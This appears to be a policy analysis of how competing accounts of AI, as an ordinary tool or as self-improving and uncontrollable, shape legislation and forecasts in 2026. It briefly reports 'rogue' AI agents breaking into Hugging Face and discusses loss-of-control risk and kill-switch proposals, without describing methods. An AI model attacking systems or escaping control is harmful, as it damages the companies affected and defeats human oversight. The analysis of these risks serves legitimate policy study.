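Sanders's bill would act earliest. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and to enforce such a ban, officials would need to stop a company well before it had a machine that far exceeded the best humans. But experts don't agree on which earlier ability should count as the warning sign.

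According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Senator Hawley said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product." His plan would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would confirm that criminal hacking laws apply to both. A legal group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer-access law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that criminal laws are awkward to apply to AI agents because they often require proof of intent. He recommended strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was at fault.

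Liability works under both accounts of AI when the company responsible can pay for the harm. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent annual risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. That gives it far too little reason to be careful. People who expect ordinary accidents can reasonably rely on liability, but those who expect catastrophes need measures that take effect before the harm occurs.

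Hawley seems to accept this, because he also has a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal that would make the Department of Energy test advanced AI, and it lists loss of control as a danger. His approach therefore doesn't fit neatly into either camp, since he calls AI a product to establish who pays but justifies testing by treating it as something that might escape.

The last proposal in the table comes from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Its article *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* argues that automated AI research is dangerous and urgent enough for Congress to create a committee of both chambers. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* is less certain about the danger but still recommends some preparation. One of its reasons is that a public frightened by disruption might demand badly designed measures,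 such as broad bans on new data centers. Officials have reason to prevent that even if they doubt that AI will ever improve itself.

### The same technology in other capitals

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, contains both accounts of AI. Most of it regulates uses, such as software that screens job applicants, an approach that suits a technology people deploy one task at a time. A separate part covers general-purpose models and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The Act's preamble also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

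In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, because it wanted to reduce the burden on European businesses. The rules for AI built into products such as machinery could be delayed until as late as August 2028. The proposal kept the main duties for the most powerful models, so the Commission was most willing to relax the part of the law that treats AI as an ordinary business tool.

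The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had forecast much faster progress than that proposal suggests. In May 2025 she said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. Officials who expect such rapid progress can still see adoption as the urgent task. In October 2025 the Commission published Apply AI, a strategy mainly intended to get European industry and public services to use more AI.

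Britain has changed how it describes the risks of AI. At a summit it hosted in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech. The government had narrowed what it meant by "safety," but the institute kept studying whether people could lose control of AI.

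The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when it dropped the word "safety" and renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI. The SAFE AI Act, proposed later, would give the same office much stronger powers, allowing it to slow the industry down.

China's "AI Plus" policy, which its cabinet published in August 2025, is the clearest example of an adoption policy. It aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It targets more than 70 percent penetration for new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Like the American figures for business adoption, such targets depend heavily on what officials count, and a country could meet them even if people used AI only lightly.

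Trump claimed in September 2026 that President Xi Jinping had announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI. But even as it promotes adoption, China requires developers to register their public chatbots with the authorities and submit them to security assessments. These rules mostly control what models output, so they are weak evidence that China would slow research inside its companies.

International bodies have asked for more than most national governments have offered. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety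 group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. The United States and China, the two countries with the leading developers, did not join the Paris Call.

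Most of the European, British and Chinese policies described here date from before the autumn of 2026, which limits the comparison between governments. These policies show how those governments described AI when the evidence of acceleration was weaker, but not how they would respond to METR's findings or to an attack like the Hugging Face one in their own countries.

### Why officials chose as they did

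Recent events are the best-documented reason for the change in Congress. In a September letter, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that attacks by rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. But they already had a bill, as did Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, who want every advanced system to have a "kill switch." Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the warnings revived existing proposals. Events may also have inspired the limits on pace in the SAFE AI Act, but this is only an inference. Amodei's essay, which called for such limits less than three months before the draft appeared, may have mattered just as much.

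Officials who knew about the same attack reached opposite conclusions, so events can't explain why they disagreed. Many of those who opposed new rules cited China, but their public statements don't establish that this reason decided the matter for them. Citing China also doesn't show which account of AI they accept, since an official who thinks of AI as an export industry wants to beat China, and so does one who thinks the first superintelligence will disarm every rival.

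Ulnicane cites an old objection by the economist Paul Krugman that countries don't compete the way companies do, because one country's progress can benefit the others. This is a strong reply to officials who worry about market share, but a much weaker one to those who worry about weapons.

The remarks by Downing and Knott are also direct evidence of distrust of the messenger. This distrust wasn't confined to Republicans. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that people who made extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. It is harder to tell whether distrust caused anyone's opposition. A lawmaker who already dislikes regulation has a motive to question the people asking for it, and Knott's complaint about big business and big government would apply to almost any industry.

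Ideology explains the general pattern of members' positions. Democrats mostly wanted binding rules, while Republican leaders mostly wanted companies to take responsibility. But Hawley broke with his party's leaders, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session, and Democrats disagreed about whether to ban superintelligence or only review models. The link between party and view of AI is inferred, because most members said what they wanted to do about AI but not how fast they expected it to improve.

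The way Congress divides work among committees probably explains its delay on AI better than it explains what members believe about AI. The Senate working group wrote in 2024 that AI doesn't fit neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction, and AFP gave the same reason in 2026 for Congress's slow response. Some House members privately objected to a select committee because it might intrude on existing ones. The senior Democrat who doubted Coxon supported a select committee, because it would be "a waste" for the member's own staff to learn so much about AI.

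A committee's remit may also affect how its members describe AI. The September hearing, held by a homeland security subcommittee, was about defending the country against "AI agent attacks." A labor committee would presumably have asked about jobs, and a commerce committee about competition. Confirming this would require comparing many hearings.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which will partly test how much party matters. If the bills then move quickly, Republican leadership was probably the main obstacle. If they stall in disputes between committees, or because Democrats share Peters's worry about China, party will look less important. Trump could still veto whatever passes, so committee and floor votes will be better evidence than the number of new laws.

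## How competing accounts affect policy decisions

Descriptions of AI change what people say they want from government, but the measured effects are mostly small, and nearly all come from studies of the public. The one large experiment on legislators and AI measured whether they clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar, and none of the experiments below measured votes.

The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) says that views about AI's trajectory shape how policymakers rank its risks, "often implicitly." That is plausible, but officials' own explanations can't confirm it, because people often find reasons for a position they already hold. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), lawmakers called recent misbehavior by AI agents "a warning shot to us all."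 They had already sponsored laws on advanced AI, so those incidents can't be why they came to favor regulation, though the incidents may have helped them persuade colleagues.

An experiment can separate cause from justification by giving similar groups different accounts at random and comparing what they do.

### Experiments on officials

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions at random. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave facts about AI and included a fact sheet, and the rest, used as a control, described only the think tank. Each version emphasized either technological competition or ethics.

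*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) measured engagement by counting clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Competition and ethics attracted equal interest, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this held in both parties.

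Those percentages are relative, so if 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to a story. Getting a legislator's attention is also only the first step toward a law. The experiment didn't compare describing AI as a business tool with describing it as something that improves itself. But it is evidence against the idea that officials will listen only to arguments about growth and rivalry. Legislators in states that hadn't yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond, so the first account an inexperienced legislature hears may have an advantage.

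Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes another experiment, which measured the opinions of 232 elected local officials, including mayors and school board members, on policies unrelated to AI. Each read strong or weak evidence on two of four policies, such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence from one small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

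Evidence about where AI is heading looks more like the weak kind. METR's study of AI research, for example, covers only Anthropic, and outsiders can't see much of the evidence. An official who isn't persuaded may be responding sensibly. Neither experiment tested what officials do when credible experts contradict each other, as they do about AI.

Even basic surveys of officials are scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers' views on AI. A newer survey covers 111 American national security practitioners, including former under secretaries and retired generals (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and more than half thought the risk of a catastrophic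 loss of control was already at or above the highest level they would accept.

That is much earlier than the LEAP panel's median of 2050, although the definitions differ. The result also suggests that belief in rapid progress isn't enough to produce binding rules, since many people close to power held that belief while Washington still relied on voluntary promises. The survey closed on July 15, just before news of the attack on Hugging Face. The organizers could learn how much the attack changed respondents' minds by asking the same people the same questions again.

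### Experiments on the public

Officials answer to voters, so accounts of AI could also affect policy through public opinion. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician. Of those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene.

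The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The balanced statement, which said the future was uncertain and promised to both promote AI and protect workers, raised it by 4. So hearing that the outcome is uncertain didn't make people want to wait. But about six in ten people wanted intervention even after reading the optimistic statement, so the statements changed the size of an existing majority.

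The statements didn't get people to act. Respondents could choose a real petition on Change.org, and those who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign one. About 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did. The statements also brought people's views closer together, because each had more effect on those who initially disagreed with it. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians, who often look for issues that divide voters, had mostly not taken up AI as an issue.

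A forecast's date seems to matter even less than its tone. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. UC Merced's summary, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports that the forecasts had no effect on support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Only the 2060 date clearly increased worry about losing jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), perhaps because people found it more believable. A campaigner who wants urgent action may therefore gain little from giving an earlier date.

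Menon and Zhang asked only about jobs, and at a time when AI was much weaker. Many members of Congress did call for action after Coxon's warning in September 2026, so a date can apparently matter when someone resigns to announce it. But that was a single episode with no control group, and it came soon after a real attack.

### Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

*The distraction argument* holds that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy, and that this benefits AI companies. O'Shaughnessy (2023) made an early version of it in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. O'Shaughnessy accepted that governments could in theory address both kinds of risk, but argued that limited time, money and political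 capital often force a choice. The journal *Nature* had been blunter in an editorial that summer: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar* quotes this sentence in order to rebut it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. Some participants read five news items about AI threatening humanity's survival, while others read about immediate harms or benefits, or read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely or serious those outcomes were.

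The items about survival raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still rated as more likely. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious present harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such fall in the third and largest experiment.

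*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses these results to argue that concern about one danger tends to strengthen concern about others. The first experiment partly supports this, because reading about extinction also raised people's estimates of AI's ability to cause present harm, but the effect was weaker in the third. The safer conclusion is that worrying about one kind of danger doesn't much reduce worry about the other.

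Different AI dangers could still compete for attention in a legislature, because a committee has limited time for hearings, whereas a survey respondent can rate every danger as serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments don't show what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

The available evidence about institutions mostly counts against the claim that concern about extinction distracts from AI's present harms, at least before autumn 2026. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by American state AI committees with research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation came up in 44 percent of the committees' reports, but none of them covered AI pursuing its own goals, which appeared in 48 percent of the research papers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage into six kinds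 of risk, and existential risk came fourth in Europe and fifth elsewhere. Biden's 2023 executive order followed months of public argument about extinction, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs.

O'Shaughnessy's best example is the set of voluntary commitments the White House negotiated in 2023, which applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Altman's proposal for licensing was likewise "not for what these models are capable of today." A rule aimed at future systems can exempt every product on sale even if the officials who wrote it care deeply about present harms, so the example doesn't depend on attention. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't test for such exemptions, but anyone can check for them by reading the rule.

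O'Shaughnessy also worried that treating AI as a national security matter moves decisions into forums that exclude civil rights groups. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 and the themes that recurred. Such a study can show which accounts dominated a hearing, but not whether different witnesses would have produced a different law.

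The two kinds of harm have also become harder to separate. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company suffered real losses, and the incident also raised concerns about AI escaping control. A rule requiring developers to test and contain their agents would address both kinds of harm.

### Who gains from each account

*AGI Hype*, a post on an online forum, makes the commercial version of the distraction argument by comparing policies aimed at AGI with policies aimed at ordinary AI. If AGI arrives, nobody can say how today's policies of either kind will affect AI companies. If it doesn't arrive, only the policies aimed at ordinary AI will restrict the companies' products. Companies should therefore prefer that governments concentrate on AGI.

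That argument holds only if the AGI policies do little harm to the companies. The SAFE AI Act and Sanders's ban on superintelligence would both hurt a leading AI company more than most privacy rules. The argument works better against a policy like the 2023 commitments, which placed few demands on products already on the market.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) questions whether warnings of extinction help the industry raise money. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, around the time the warnings spread, but ChatGPT could have caused both. Even if the warnings attracted investment, some of it could pay for work on present harms. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, although readers can judge the argument without trusting the institute.

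Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, report that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilization. They also report that people became more concerned when messages mentioned jobs, relationships or mental health.

A company that wants no new rules gains from the claim that AI is an ordinary business tool, because existing law then seems sufficient and any further rule looks like a burden. The claim also helps the company keep its research private, since regulators who look only at products on sale have no reason to inspect it. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted speculative predictions. Meta was developing advanced AI itself, so it stood to benefit from that view.

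People who regard AI as a tool can still support regulating it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, and most of the EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI. As a commenter on *AGI Hype* pointed out, people who profit from predicting AGI could still be right, and the best policy depends on whether they are.

Lobbying records would be better evidence than speeches. The distraction argument fits well when a company warns about superintelligence while opposing every rule on privacy or copyright. The reverse argument fits when a company calls AI a normal tool and opposes both product rules and inspections of its laboratory. A company might also use whichever account helps at the time, presenting AI to customers as dependable software and to a defense committee as a matter of national survival.

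### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts can also affect events directly. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a regular rate. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." The semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to.

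A forecast of early AGI could likewise help make itself true by attracting money, but only if its timeline is feasible. Suppose AGI requires $1 trillion of research and companies spend $100 billion a year, so it would take ten years. If a confident forecast of five years persuades investors to double the spending, AGI arrives in five. But if AGI actually requires $10 trillion, it will still take 50 years at the doubled rate, and the investors will have lost a lot of money.

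Forecasts can start races between countries. If American officials expect China to automate AI research by 2028, they may relax safety rules to do it first. Chinese officials may do the same in response, and the technology would then arrive sooner than either government would have chosen. O'Shaughnessy warned in 2023 that belief in imminent superintelligence could push the United States toward more extreme restrictions on China's access to chips, which could worsen the conflict between the two countries.

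Regulation can make a good warning look wrong. If a forecast of disaster leads governments to require safeguards that work, the disaster doesn't happen, and someone grading the forecast later would mark it wrong. A forecast that the danger is small can increase the danger by making officials complacent.

Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social circles, so their mistakes may reinforce one another. Several forecasts that agree on 2030 are weaker evidence than they seem if the forecasters read each other's work and the companies plan their spending around that date.

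### Why officials make little use of forecasts

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because most forecasts don't estimate how a decision would change the outcome. An official told of a 20 percent chance of disaster still doesn't know whether inspections would cut it to 5 percent or only to 19. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under different policies.

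In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of major risks, panelists estimated several dangers under different assumptions about AI progress. Their estimates help officials see how much the risks depend on the speed of progress, but officials cannot simply choose slower progress. It would be more useful to ask panelists to compare the risks under two different laws.

Even those answers would need careful interpretation. Forecasters might say that catastrophe is more likely if governments require licenses because governments are more likely to require them once AI has become dangerous, not because licenses cause catastrophes. Forecasters need to be asked what would happen if the same government, facing the same facts, did or didn't adopt the rule.

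Forecasts also can't determine which outcomes matter most, so two officials can accept the same probability and still disagree about how much growth to give up for safety. Sarma and colleagues note that agencies rarely build forecasts into their planning unless someone senior requires it.

### Deciding before experts agree

Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to handle without preparation. AI that automates its own research arguably meets all three conditions, even for an official who thinks it unlikely.

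The next step is to decide in advance which observations will prompt officials to reconsider. Without such a list, people tend to explain away whatever happens. Officials can also prepare while they wait, as the table shows for three kinds of policy that Sarma and colleagues discuss.

| Policy | What should prompt a review | What to build beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | A dangerous ability, or AI doing more than half of AI research | Expert staff with access to models before release |
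| Jobs | Displacement or falling wages | Room in the budget for unemployment insurance, retraining programs and benefits that workers keep between jobs |
| Research and skills | No trigger; support continues throughout | Training programs and computing infrastructure |

For the middle row, a government can wait for job losses before paying extra benefits, but it has to create the system that pays them beforehand, because the legislation may take years. Retraining might not help much if AI automated many kinds of office work at once, because there might be few new jobs to train for.

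Sarma and colleagues don't want these triggers to work automatically. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. It is hard to know beforehand which milestone will matter or what the right response will be. A trigger that starts a review doesn't require officials to choose a response in advance, but they can hold the review and then do nothing. A law could make that harder by naming the agency responsible and requiring it to publish a decision within, say, 30 days.

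Some measures are useful however AI develops, including expert staff, the ability to test models, and forums where governments can coordinate. These are sensible places to start, but most of them help a government notice a danger sooner and prepare for it, rather than stop it. It is harder to decide on measures that would help if AI develops one way but have serious downsides if it develops another way.

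### When acting early beats waiting

Suppose a government must choose between inspecting AI companies now and waiting two years, by which time it will know whether progress is fast or slow. It estimates a 20 percent chance that progress is fast. These numbers are invented.

Setting up inspections costs 5, now or later. If progress is fast, AI does 20 of damage when inspections are already in place, and 60 when they start late. If progress is slow, AI does no damage, but a government that acted early must pay *R* to reverse course, for instance by ending contracts and winning back firms that moved abroad. The expected costs are:

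- acting now: 5 + (0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × *R*) = 9 + 0.8*R*
- waiting: 0.2 × (5 + 60) = 13

Acting now costs less than waiting if reversing the decision costs less than 5. If reversal costs 2, acting now costs 10.6 and is better than waiting. If reversal costs 10, acting now costs 17 and waiting is better, even though the danger is the same.

The reversal cost also determines how much the experts' disagreement matters. If it is 2, acting now is better whenever the chance of fast progress is above about 15 percent, so an expert who says 20 percent and one who says 60 percent should give the same advice. If it is 10, the threshold rises to about 27 percent, and only the second expert should recommend acting now. Making a rule easier to undo can therefore lead experts to agree on policy even when their forecasts differ.

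The answer also depends on how much damage a delay allows:

| Damage if inspections start late | Expected cost of waiting | Acting now, reversal costs 2 | Acting now, reversal costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | 10.6 | 17 |
| 60 | 13 | 10.6 | 17 |
| 200 | 41 | 10.6 | 17 |

In the top row, the government can catch up quickly and should wait in both cases. Good monitoring can put it in that position by giving earlier warning. In the bottom row, it should act now in both cases, unless reversing course would cost more than 40.

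### When triggers fail and precautions backfire

People who expect an intelligence explosion think the world is in the bottom row. Sarma and colleagues concede that watching and updating may be unrealistic if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, because the most important decisions could come before the evidence. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect. Officials may also not notice the trigger in time. Even after METR's investigation, it is unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

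One remedy is to pass emergency powers and train inspectors in advance, and decide later whether to use them. This is easier to reverse than a full licensing system because companies don't have to reorganize around unused powers. But a government may be tempted to use them against companies it dislikes, and the powers don't help if the danger develops where inspectors can't see it.

Critics of precaution reply that early rules can do harm even when progress is fast. Compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, and licensing could drive out open models, leaving a few firms in control of the technology. Rules might also keep hospitals and utilities from using AI to defend themselves. If inspections had these effects in the example, fast progress with inspections in place might cause damage of 50 instead of 20. Acting now would then lead to a loss of at least 15, compared with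 13 for waiting, so waiting would be better even if reversing course were free.

Some of these losses are hard to see, because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. The damage from a disaster is easier to imagine, and officials who fear being blamed for one may give it too much weight. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument for overpreparing, taken to extremes, could justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. An official can guard against this by asking what evidence would make a measure no longer worthwhile. If no evidence would, the case for the measure doesn't depend on the forecast.

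Policymakers can reduce the risk that a rule will concentrate power, for example by exempting small developers or paying for inspections from public funds. An expiry date makes a rule easier to reverse in principle, but companies that have already paid to comply may want to keep a rule that holds back new competitors, so removing it can become politically harder every year. An expiry date also lets opponents of a useful rule end it by blocking a vote to renew it.
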